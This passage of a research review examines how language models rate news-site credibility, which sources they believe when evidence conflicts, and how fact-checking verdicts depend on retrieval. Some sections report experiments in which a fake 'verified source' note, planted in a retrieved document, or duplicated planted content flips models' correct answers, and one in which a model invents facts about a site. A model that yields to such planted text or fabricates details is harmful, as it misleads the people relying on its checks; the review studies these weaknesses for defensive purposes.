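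The method may explain some of this apparent political bias. Left-leaning sites in the sample have higher expert ratings on average, so a model that exaggerates the difference between good and bad sites would appear to favour the left even if politics played no part in its ratings.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* by comparing sites with the same NewsGuard label. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models were Llama 4 Maverick, the largest Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. Among the sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think this is probably because extremist language and misinformation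 often occur together in training data, so the models also reject legitimate right-leaning journalism that uses some of the same vocabulary. Another possible explanation is that reliable right-leaning sites tend to have scores closer to 60, which would make them harder to classify.

Both studies measure the models' lean relative to the experts, so their results depend on the experts being neutral. If the experts leaned left, the models would lean further left than these results suggest. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* reports that the 2019–2024 audit found no such lean in NewsGuard's ratings. Small, highly partisan sites score low because they often lack the editorial practices and transparency that NewsGuard looks for. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) also gives more low ratings to sources on the right, which it attributes to the sources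 people submit, partisan disinformation networks and anti-science positions, though this is its own account.

Yang and Menczer could change a model's lean with one sentence in the prompt. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites when told that they identified as Republicans, and all except o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites when told that they identified as Democrats. Telling the models that they identified as Independents helped most. Five then showed no significant lean, the other four showed a smaller liberal lean, and every model matched the experts better than in its default setting. Averaging the ratings from all three roles worked about as well but takes three times as many requests. This sensitivity could be a problem in products that adapt to a user's politics, since they might also change which outlets they trust.

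### The reasons models give

Loru and colleagues also asked each model for keywords to justify its rating. The models gave terms about neutrality, transparency and factual reporting for reliable sites, and "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias" for unreliable ones. These sound like a professional rater's reasons. But when the models had to pick the words on the homepage that had decided the rating, they often chose "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable sites. The first two are poor evidence, since reputable American news sites mention both presidents all the time.

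Loru and colleagues conclude that the models may depend on word associations and prior knowledge instead of applying standards of quality. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. The keywords are fairly weak evidence for their conclusion, because the words a model lists may not be the ones that produced its rating. Removing politicians' names from the homepages and seeing whether the ratings change would test it more directly.

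A second experiment compared how Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50 Italian adults ranked criteria for judging whether a website is reliable. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable. Both ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini also consistently ranked transparency about ownership in its top three, while the participants rarely chose it and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. Gemini's stated criteria were therefore closer to NewsGuard's than the participants' were.

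Gemini's ratings were also closer to NewsGuard's than the participants' were. On the 27 Italian sites that both groups assessed, Gemini identified the unreliable sites but also rated many reliable ones unreliable. The participants' answers had practically no relation to NewsGuard's, so untrained readers are a poor standard for this task. Gemini chose its criteria before reading any pages, so its ranking of them shows what it associates with reliability in general, which may not be what decided its ratings.

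### Knowing a reputation and assessing a page

A model can rate a source by recalling its reputation or by examining what it publishes. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes the credibility of a source from that of a piece of content. The two can differ because, as Lin and colleagues note, low-quality sites often republish accurate reports from agencies such as the Associated Press.

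A site's reputation seems to account for much of models' success at rating credibility. When Loru and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash only a site's address, its F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with only the address and 0.79 with the homepage.

Models have no reputation to recall when they rate a new site. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) gives examples of models rating such sites anyway. In one, Llama 3.3 gave migrationcenter.co.uk a medium credibility rating because its name suggested a specialist site about British immigration and visas. The researchers say this guess about the site was wrong. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) gives the site a low credibility rating.

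MBFC also rates gooddaytemple.com low. Llama gave the same rating, but its explanation cited only a lack of information about the site and a "vague" name. The same reasoning would give a low rating to any honest new site with an unusual name. Gemma 3, a Google model, rated the site medium and described it as a charity in Temple City, California, with four stars from Charity Navigator. The researchers call this information false. Gemma's invented answer is arguably worse than Llama's guess because it looks researched.

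Eldifrawi and colleagues propose rating a site by its articles without telling the model the site's name. Llama 3.3 checks each article's facts against a Google search and labels the article for political bias, propaganda and a deceptive title. Recent articles count for more. An article's weight is 1/(y_r − y_i + 1), where y_r is the year of the site's newest article and y_i is the year of the article itself. An article from the newest year has a weight of 1, and one from nine years earlier has 0.1. The program adds up the weights for each label and divides each sum by the total weight. A decision tree, a series of simple tests on these shares, then rates the site's credibility as low, medium or high.

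The researchers tested this on 300 sites, 100 from each of MBFC's three levels, with 25,141 articles in total. Accuracy was 88.4% with the dates taken into account and 83.4% without them. The dates may not explain the whole gain, because the undated version seems to have used raw counts of articles instead of shares. The labels for factual accuracy and propaganda contributed the most, while a score for page design contributed nothing.

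They also tested 60 sites with articles published after Llama 3.3's release, and the method rated 92% of them correctly. GPT-5.5 rated only 56% of the same sites correctly using only what it had learned in training. This comparison favours the new method, because its decision tree had learned from MBFC's ratings of other sites, while GPT-5.5 was given no examples of them. Only 30 of the 60 sites were new, and the rest were established sites with new articles. Still, the method made only five errors, one of them on Metro, an established British newspaper, so it must have rated at least 26 of the 30 new sites correctly.

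The method needs enough articles from each site, and all its errors involved sites with fewer than eight. The researchers had only five articles from act.tv, one from 2025 and four from 2016. Newer articles count more, so the 2025 article carried 1/1.4, or 71%, of the weight, and when Llama wrongly labelled it factual, the site's rating rose from medium to high. The method also rated Fox News high based on a single accurate article, although MBFC rates it low. A new site may not have eight articles, and its operator could publish harmless ones first to build up a good record.

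### Grading individual health pages

Claim checkers usually have to decide whether to trust a single page, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. In *On the Viability of Exploiting Large Language Models for Misinformation Annotation*, Landrove, Fernández-Pichel and Losada had GPT-4o mini grade web pages about health treatments from 0 to 2, separately for usefulness, support for the treatment, and credibility. They tried 32 versions of the prompt on repeated samples of 1,000 pages and compared the grades with those of TREC's assessors.

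For credibility, kappa was between 0.00 and 0.04 with every prompt, which is practically no better than chance. People find credibility difficult to judge too, but an earlier study that Landrove and colleagues cite found a median kappa of 0.44 between human judges. Kappa was higher for usefulness (0.11 to 0.59, depending on the prompt) and stance (0.09 to 0.50), and including the user's question in the prompt generally helped with both.

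For most prompts, the model's credibility grades were off by an average of only about a third of a grade. Kappa can still be near zero with such a small error if most pages get the same grade. The model failed to pick out the pages that differed from the rest, which a claim checker needs to do. For example, the assessors gave low credibility to a site that promoted the ankle brace it sold as a help in recovering from tendinitis, but the model rated the site highly credible.

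These results may differ from those for whole sites because the prompt contained the page's text but had no place for its address, so the model may often have been unable to use the site's reputation. The study used one small model from 2024, and a preliminary test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 showed similar trends. Larger or newer models may do better.

### Where the ratings are dependable

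Models are most accurate on sites whose credibility is clearly high or low. The six models that Loru and colleagues tested identified between 85% and 97% of the sites NewsGuard considers unreliable, and they were often more than 90% accurate on sites with a high or low MBFC rating. They disagreed most about sites with a medium rating. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of these unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. Neither "reliable" nor "unreliable" is the right answer for a medium-rated site, so a checker would do better to ask for a score.

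Good sites are less safe than bad ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of the sites NewsGuard considers reliable, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%.

Models also do well on some very well-known sites. For example, all nine of Yang and Menczer's models rated Reuters above 0.9. In general, though, a site's popularity mainly affected whether a model could rate it. Among the sites that models did rate, Yang and Menczer found no clear link between popularity and agreement with the experts.

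These studies give little reason to rely on a model's unaided rating of a new site or a single page. The detailed results come mostly from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and the overall accuracy figure for GPT-5.5 does not show whether newer models are better at rating reliable or middling sites. In all of these experiments, researchers asked the models directly for a rating. A model that rates sources well when asked may still not act on its ratings when search results disagree.

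## Which source does a model believe when results disagree?

To test which sources a model relies on, researchers give it two that conflict and measure which one its answer follows. The model's own credibility ratings don't show this directly.

### Measuring preference from answers

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which sources models favour, using facts about invented people, places and organisations so that no model could have learned the answers in training. They started with 373 fictional entities and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. When the prompt named no sources, the models chose the changed detail about half the time, so neither version was noticeably more plausible. The sources were also invented and were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users.

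In one pair, the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 14 August 1987, and a social media user called @AthleticRecess3286 gives it as 15 October 1986. The model sees both descriptions as tables and has to answer A or B. Schuster and her or his colleagues would learn little from the letter alone, so they record the probability that the model assigns to each letter and scale the two to add up to 1. They do this once without sources and once with them. Source preference is the change in the probability of the registry's date:

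SP = P(registry's date, sources named) − P(registry's date, no sources named)

As a made-up example, suppose that when the sources aren't named, a model gives the registry's date a probability of 0.54 and the user's date 0.36, with the rest going to other words. Scaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 gives the registry's date 0.54/0.90, or 0.60. If naming the sources raises this to 0.80, the preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Many models favour whichever table comes first, so the researchers also show every pair in the opposite order. If the registry's date then rises from 0.40 to 0.56, the change is 16 points, and the average for the pair is 18 points. A model whose only preference was for the first table would score zero, because naming the sources wouldn't change its probabilities.

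### Institutions, popular sources and the right expert

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, all released in 2024 or early 2025. Every model preferred information with a named source to information marked "No source available". When both sides had a source, the combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both governments and newspapers above individuals and social media users.

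The models also preferred newspapers with a large circulation and social media accounts with many followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers presented the same figures as article IDs, so large numbers alone don't explain it. A person's age, gender and academic title made little difference.

Trusting a registry over an anonymous account is sensible for a date of birth, but trusting a government over everyone else about its own conduct would be less sensible. The experiment didn't test that kind of claim, because it used neutral facts such as dates, budgets and headquarters. It also made the conflicting answers equally plausible, which they often aren't for real claims.

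Other experiments suggest that how models rank sources depends on the subject. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of texts with the same content but different publishers. The models chose the text attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Models may also find a source more credible when it sounds like the expected kind of expert, even if its statement is empty. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people found a scientist more credible than a spiritual leader even when both made empty spiritual-sounding statements. Models mostly rated the spiritual leader higher until the researchers replaced the statements with equally empty ones in the vocabulary of physics.

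A model's preference for a source does most harm when it outweighs the content. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. It compared pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse result came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and tasks). When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse result 2% of the time. Swapping the site names while keeping the content fixed also changed the models' choices. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so source preference isn't confined to older or smaller models. However, choosing a product, hotel or paper is a different task from checking a claim.

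A claim checker can also decline to choose. Schuster and colleagues repeated their main test with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the best answer when two dates are equally plausible and neither has a source. Seven of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 3%, and only one, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, gave it a probability above 50%. Naming the sources made little difference for most models.

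### Repetition can reverse the ranking

A model can come to prefer a weak source over a strong one if the weak source's information appears twice. Schuster and colleagues set one government source against social media users in three ways and measured how far the model's preference moved from its original value.

| Social media evidence in the prompt | Average shift | Source the models then favoured |
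|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

Repeating a table from the same user reversed the preference in all 13 models, while naming two sources above a single table barely changed it. A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, giving some weight to a second source and none to a repeat from the same one. Repetition also swayed the models when the duplicated table had no source. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) had already found that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 gave up answers from memory more readily when the prompt repeated the evidence against them.

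This is a serious weakness for web search, where many pages copy the same report and several websites may agree because someone planted a story on all of them. Warning the model helps only a little. When Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let repetition influence them, the effect weakened, but in most cases the original ranking did not return.

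They had more success with training. They took Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and kept one copy unchanged as a teacher. A second copy, the student, saw the same conflicts both with and without a duplicate table, and learned to give the answer probabilities that the teacher gave *without* the duplicate. The training penalty was

L = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without duplicate) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with duplicate)

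where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The larger weight teaches the student to ignore the duplicate, and the smaller one keeps its other preferences in place. Training used only 12 of the fictional entities, with newspapers and individuals as sources. The test used the other 361, with governments and social media users.

The trained model also received a prompt telling it to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government source and information with no source, the shift caused by repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. Without repetition, the model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, or 72.5% of its original size. In conflicts between a government source and social media, the shift caused by repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government source grew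 from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

These results come from one small model and reflect the combined effect of the training and the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicate tables would have solved the problem in their experiment. Real websites reword what they copy, which makes duplicates harder to find, and nobody has tested the trained model on such pages. Training a model to ignore repetition could also make it undervalue independent sources that agree.

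### Asking a model is not the same as watching it choose

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them conflicting facts. They compared the answers with the models' behaviour on 15 contrasts, such as newspaper against individual or old against young, which gave 195 comparisons across 13 models. In 139 of them, the stated preference went in the same direction as the behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, both were significant but went in opposite directions. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people's information over older people's but rated older people more credible when asked.

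Asking a model directly therefore usually shows which source it favours, but exaggerates how strongly. It also makes models look more alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the models' rankings was 0.59 when the rankings were based on behaviour and 0.77 when they were based on stated preferences. Yang and Menczer also asked for ratings directly, which may partly explain why they found strong agreement between models' ratings of news sites.

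Khan and colleagues found that the match between models' stated rankings of sources and the rankings shown by their choices varied widely across models and kinds of source. GPT-4.1 mini seemed to favour accounts with fewer followers when they asked it directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when it chose between articles. They also tried prompting models to disregard sources, which was largely ineffective. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) describes a similar gap outside news. Models from 2024 rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to rely on an algorithm's predictions even when the experts had performed better.

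Developers of a claim checker therefore need to test the model on conflicting evidence in the format it will receive, even if it scores well on a credibility questionnaire.

### One note from a "verified source"

A source can also conflict with what the model already knows. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (September 2026), Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. The flip rate is the share of originally correct answers that changed to the wrong answer in the note.

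| Model | Wrong without the endorsement | Correct answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Seven of the eight models each abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, although only about 77% of its responses were in a form the researchers could score. Knowing more trivia did not reliably protect a model, since Grok 4.20 made few mistakes on its own but abandoned its correct answers at the highest rate.

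In all five open models, the note flipped the fewest answers when it hedged its suggestion of the wrong answer and the most when it attributed the same answer to a "verified source". Grok 4.20's error rate rose by 0.8 points when a user claiming to be a domain expert gave the wrong answer, compared with 79.6 points when the answer was attributed to a verified source. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore do little to protect it from a false source.

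Some deference is reasonable, because a model that never revised its answers would be useless for checking claims about events after its training. But the notes contained no evidence beyond the word "verified", which anyone can put on a web page.

Kumar and Chopra reduced the effect by changing the models' internal activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. They averaged the activations for prompts with an endorsement and for prompts without one, and the difference between the averages gave them an "authority direction". They then removed that direction while the model was answering. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new list is

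h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h and v each had only two numbers, h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0) would give h′ = (0, 4). This removes the part of h that points along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Before doing this, the researchers removed any overlap between v and the model's general assistant persona, so that the change would not simply make the model a less obedient assistant.

On trivia prompts with a false endorsement, this lowered Qwen 3.5's rate of wrong answers from 42.7% to 5.2%. The rate fell by 16 to 30 points in GPT-OSS and the two OLMo models, but only from 58.7% to 55.8% in Gemma 4. Accuracy did not detectably change on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, or GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. But these tests used only 300 and 200 questions per model, so they could have missed losses of roughly 6 to 14 points.

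The researchers did not test whether the altered models still make good use of correct sources, which is an important gap for claim verification. They computed the authority direction from correct endorsements as well as false ones, so removing it might make a model less responsive to both.

In another version of the test, the false endorsement appeared inside a block of text formatted as a retrieved document, which is closer to web search. The four open models tested this way gave the wrong answer in 41% to 70% of cases, compared with 83% to 98% when the endorsement was a separate note. Removing a related direction, computed only from false source endorsements, lowered the rates by 23 to 31 percentage points. The test involved no real search and no second page to contradict the first.

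### A label can change the rating but not the answer

In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (November 2026) studied a milder kind of label. They showed models a proposed answer labeled as written by the model itself, another model or an unnamed author. Across 40 model versions, the same text scored an average of 0.105 points higher on a seven-point reliability scale when it was labeled as the model's own work than when it was labeled as another model's.

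This did not make the models less likely to correct mistakes. In the matched comparison, all 34 versions with usable data corrected every wrong answer under both labels. Those questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference, but a second test on harder public questions gave a similar result. Across 18 versions, ratings of wrong answers were 0.102 points higher with the "own" label, but the accuracy of the final answers differed by only 0.11 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

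The labels named AI authors, so the result may not carry over to web publishers. It also seems to conflict with the trivia results, where a label changed a great many answers. One possible reason is that many of Satla and Nagaraj's questions were logic puzzles, which a model can work out for itself, whereas it has to remember the answer to a trivia question. Checking a claim on the web is usually more like answering trivia. The wording of the labels may also matter, since "verified" implies authority and "another model" does not.

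### Topical match and signs of scholarship

Researchers studied how a page's text affects which source a model believes before they studied the effect of source names. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, asked models contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave them one web paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no". A paragraph's win rate was the share of comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with that paragraph. The models, which included GPT-4, Llama 2 and an early Claude, did not see the pages' web addresses.

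The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Opening a paragraph with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, raised it substantially. The models also could not explain their own choices well, since how convincing they rated a paragraph was only weakly related to how often it won.

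Later models still respond strongly to topical match, but they no longer seem to ignore evidence. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave six models pairs of product reviews that differed in one feature and recorded which review each model cited first. The models almost always cited on-topic reviews before off-topic ones, as they should, so it is fairer to compare the effect of using the query's words with the effect of backing claims with tests or certifications. GPT-5.2 favoured the query's words at odds of 40 to 1 and evidence at only about 2 to 1. Kimi K2 Thinking responded more to evidence, at odds of 46 to 1, than to the query's words, at 16 to 1.

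Which source is believed therefore depends on the model. The comparison with 2024 is loose, because product certifications are not scientific references and a model can cite a page first without accepting its claims. The researchers work for Sprinklr, a software company, and wanted to help businesses get cited.

All six models also strongly favoured a review dated 2026 over one dated 2019. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on invented conflicts between written summaries, figures and forecasts, and found that they followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit statements about which source was reliable. Recency is often a good guide, and it would favour Pogba's denial over the first reports that he had quit. But it would also favour a website that repeated the rumour a week later.

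## How much does the verdict depend on the evidence retrieved?

A mistake in choosing sources does no harm if the model reaches the same verdict anyway. How often such mistakes matter depends on how well the model does with good evidence and how well it does without it. A simple formula combines the two:

accuracy = r × a1 + (1 − r) × a0

Here r is the chance that the model receives decisive evidence, a1 is its accuracy when it does, and a0 is its accuracy when it does not.

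### A worked example

If decisive evidence reaches the model for 80% of claims, and the model is right 80% of the time with it and 40% of the time without it, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.72. The table varies one of these percentages at a time.

| Change | r | a1 | a0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Search finds decisive evidence more often | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
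| Model reads decisive evidence better | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Misleading pages fill the gap when search fails | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.66 |

In this example, better reading raises overall accuracy twice as much as better search does. Better reading helps on the 80% of claims that already have good evidence, while better search helps only on an extra 10%, where it raises accuracy from 0.4 to 0.8. The value of search depends on the gap between accuracy with good evidence (a1) and without it (a0), so if the two were equal, finding more evidence would not change the model's score.

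The formula treats decisive evidence as either present or absent, but a packet can contain only one of the two sentences a claim needs, or the right page next to three wrong ones. It also does not account for the likelihood that claims with hard-to-find evidence are harder to judge, so a1 may fall as r rises. The formula does not fit claims whose right verdict is "not enough information", because they have no decisive evidence to find.

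Both accuracies also depend on the model's answers before it sees any evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge claims repeatedly without evidence, then showed them correct evidence on the claims they had got wrong. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 67% of its errors when its earlier answers had varied, but only 41% when it had given the same wrong answer every time. GPT-4o mini corrected 25% of its consistent errors.

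The researchers also altered evidence to make it false and showed it to the models on claims they had judged correctly. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate model without evidence, at 88%, but its accuracy across all the claims fell to 45% after it read the false evidence. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 64% to 45%. Higher accuracy without evidence did not make a model less likely to be misled by false evidence.

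### Claim alone, retrieved evidence and gold evidence

Researchers can estimate these quantities by giving one model the same claims with no evidence, with retrieved evidence and with gold evidence. Usmanova and colleagues did this while comparing nine fact-checking methods, from random guessing to the two best systems in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. Their four datasets were AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateFEVER (climate claims checked against Wikipedia) and ClimateCheck (social media posts checked against 394,269 scientific abstracts). The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

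| Dataset | Adding retrieved evidence, 8B | Adding retrieved evidence, 70B | Replacing it with gold, 8B | Replacing it with gold, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | +21.6 | +6.8 | +16 | +14 |
| SciFact | +0.3 | +0.3 | +19 | +18 |
| ClimateCheck | −24.4 | −19.4 | +14 | +15 |
| ClimateFEVER | +3.9 | +20.1 | +20 | +22 |

Gold evidence added 14 to 22 points in every case, which is the main reason Usmanova and colleagues call retrieval the bottleneck. Retrieved evidence was much less dependable. On ClimateCheck it did more harm than good, probably because posts full of slang and hashtags share few words with scientific abstracts. The first five results of a BM25 search contained only about 6% of the gold evidence.

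The ClimateCheck results also complicate the researchers' conclusion. Replacing the retrieved abstracts with the right ones helped both models less than adding the retrieved abstracts had hurt them, so both seem to have done better with no evidence than with the right abstracts. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons appear to have used slightly different keyword searches. But if it is about right, better search alone would not have solved the problem, and the models also had trouble connecting informal claims with formal abstracts.

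Usmanova and colleagues then tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on small samples and built a simple search agent around it. After reading three passages, the agent could give a verdict or ask for a second search, which returned eight.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC accuracy (63 claims) | ClimateCheck accuracy (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
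| Agent with a possible second search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The samples are too small to conclude much from the ClimateCheck differences. Gold evidence led to one more correct verdict there than the claim alone, and four more on AVeriTeC. But the drop from 81.0% to 38.1% is a difference of 27 claims out of 63, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The drop also shows that a0 can vary widely for one model. On the full AVeriTeC test set, the same kind of keyword search found about 13% of the gold evidence. With r = 0.13 and a1 = 0.873, the formula gives an a0 of roughly 0.31. Opus achieved 0.81 with no passages, so irrelevant passages were apparently much worse than none.

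Usmanova and colleagues attribute the gap in scores between retrieved and gold evidence to retrieval, because the model and prompt stayed the same. This seems only partly right, since a model that ignored the retrieved passages would still have scored 81%. Some errors may also have been reasonable. If Opus answered "not enough evidence" because the passages were poor, it did what a careful checker should do, but that answer counts as wrong whenever the reference label is "supported" or "refuted".

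A second search helped the agent on AVeriTeC but not on ClimateCheck. The agent requested one for only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims and got 33 claims wrong, so at least 17 of its wrong verdicts came after a single search. Its errors therefore came partly from misjudging whether it had enough evidence. This agent could search only twice, and one with a full web search engine and more attempts might do considerably better.

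### Health claims and political claims

The pattern is similar for medical claims. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested models on 1,752 health claims, with evidence from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Three language models that gave only a verdict averaged a macro-F1 of 0.331 with the claim alone, 0.343 with retrieved abstracts and 0.648 with gold evidence.

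The average gain from retrieval was small, but the effect varied widely by dataset. Retrieval raised macro-F1 from 0.118 to 0.502 on PubMedQA, whose questions come from research abstracts, but lowered it from 0.257 to 0.224 on PUBHEALTH, which includes news and public-health rumours. Checking such claims may require news reports or official guidelines instead of research abstracts.

Deka and Singh also found that, for BioBERT, a small classifier trained on biomedical text, retrieval corrected wrong verdicts at a rate of 13.5% but made correct ones wrong at a rate of 28.2%. A system would therefore do better to search PubMed only for the kinds of claims where retrieval helps. When the researchers simulated this for the language models, macro-F1 rose to 0.381. They used results from the same test set to choose which claims to search for, so a real system would probably gain less.

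For political claims, a1 can be high when the evidence contains the answer. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models could reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, on its six-point scale. Standard models scored a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory, and built-in web search helped moderately. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's articles. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying the label. The result therefore strongly supports searching existing fact-checks, but it is weak evidence that models can weigh raw evidence.

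### Why a ranking error may not reach the verdict

If a search for the Pogba claim ranks the Mehr page first and drops the BBC's denial, a model trained on news from 2020 may still answer "refuted" because its training data included the denial. The verdict would be correct, so an accuracy score would not reflect the ranking error.

Models are less likely to answer from memory when they are tested on recent claims. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, collected 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations and found that models did worse on claims published after their training data ended. This suggests that they had answered some of the older claims from memory. However, *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could settle many claims from after their cut-off using older facts, for instance when a new post misdescribes a historical event or a long-standing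 policy.

A system can also get the right verdict from the wording of a claim. Usmanova and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on only the words in the claims. On ClimateCheck it was 60% accurate, while the system that won the 2025 AVeriTeC competition was 40% accurate even though it searched for evidence. The classifier had no information about the climate beyond its training claims, so it must have learned which words tend to go with which label. It would presumably fail on true claims phrased like the false ones in its training data.

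### Removing the evidence

A more direct test is to delete the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and a set of numbered sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. A model that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the supporting sentences are gone, but models often kept their verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence or none.

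The study's measure of immediate sensitivity is

IS = 1 − (accuracy after the first deletion ÷ original accuracy)

where accuracy still means agreement with the original label. GPT-4o mini had an original accuracy of 87.2% on FEVER and an IS of 0.549, so it still gave the original correct label for about 39% of claims after the first deletion. The table converts the published scores in this way. The last two rows show Llama after two kinds of extra training.

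| Model | Original accuracy | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama, standard training | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama, trained with deletions | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Low numbers in the last two columns are better, because the model should no longer give those verdicts. But the figures after one deletion are hard to interpret. A document may contain several sentences that settle the claim, so a model that cited one can legitimately use another after that one is deleted. The model may also have cited the wrong sentence.

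The figures after four deletions are more informative. By then, Gemini and Qwen had almost stopped giving the original verdicts, which doesn't fit Deng and colleagues' conclusion that untrained models depend more on memory than on the evidence. The conclusion is more plausible for GPT-4o mini and especially Llama. On SciFact, even these two lost more than 90% of their original accuracy, perhaps because they had memorized fewer of its scientific findings. The abstracts are also short, so four deletions may leave little text to cite.

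The most worrying result is for Llama with standard training, which used claims paired with their evidence. This model had the highest accuracy in the table, yet it gave nearly the same number of correct verdicts with the evidence deleted. Its training included no examples in which the evidence was missing and the right response was to abstain.

The proposed remedy, called REAL, adds those cases. Each training claim appears twice, once with the full text and once with the supporting sentences removed. Training minimises

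L = −log P(correct verdict and evidence | claim, full text) − log P("not enough information", no evidence | claim, reduced text)

Each term gets smaller as the model assigns more probability to the desired answer. Annotators had not marked every useful sentence, so the researchers also asked three other models to find supporting sentences and added those that a majority chose. Without this step, the "reduced" text might still have contained the answer, and training would have penalised the model for finding it.

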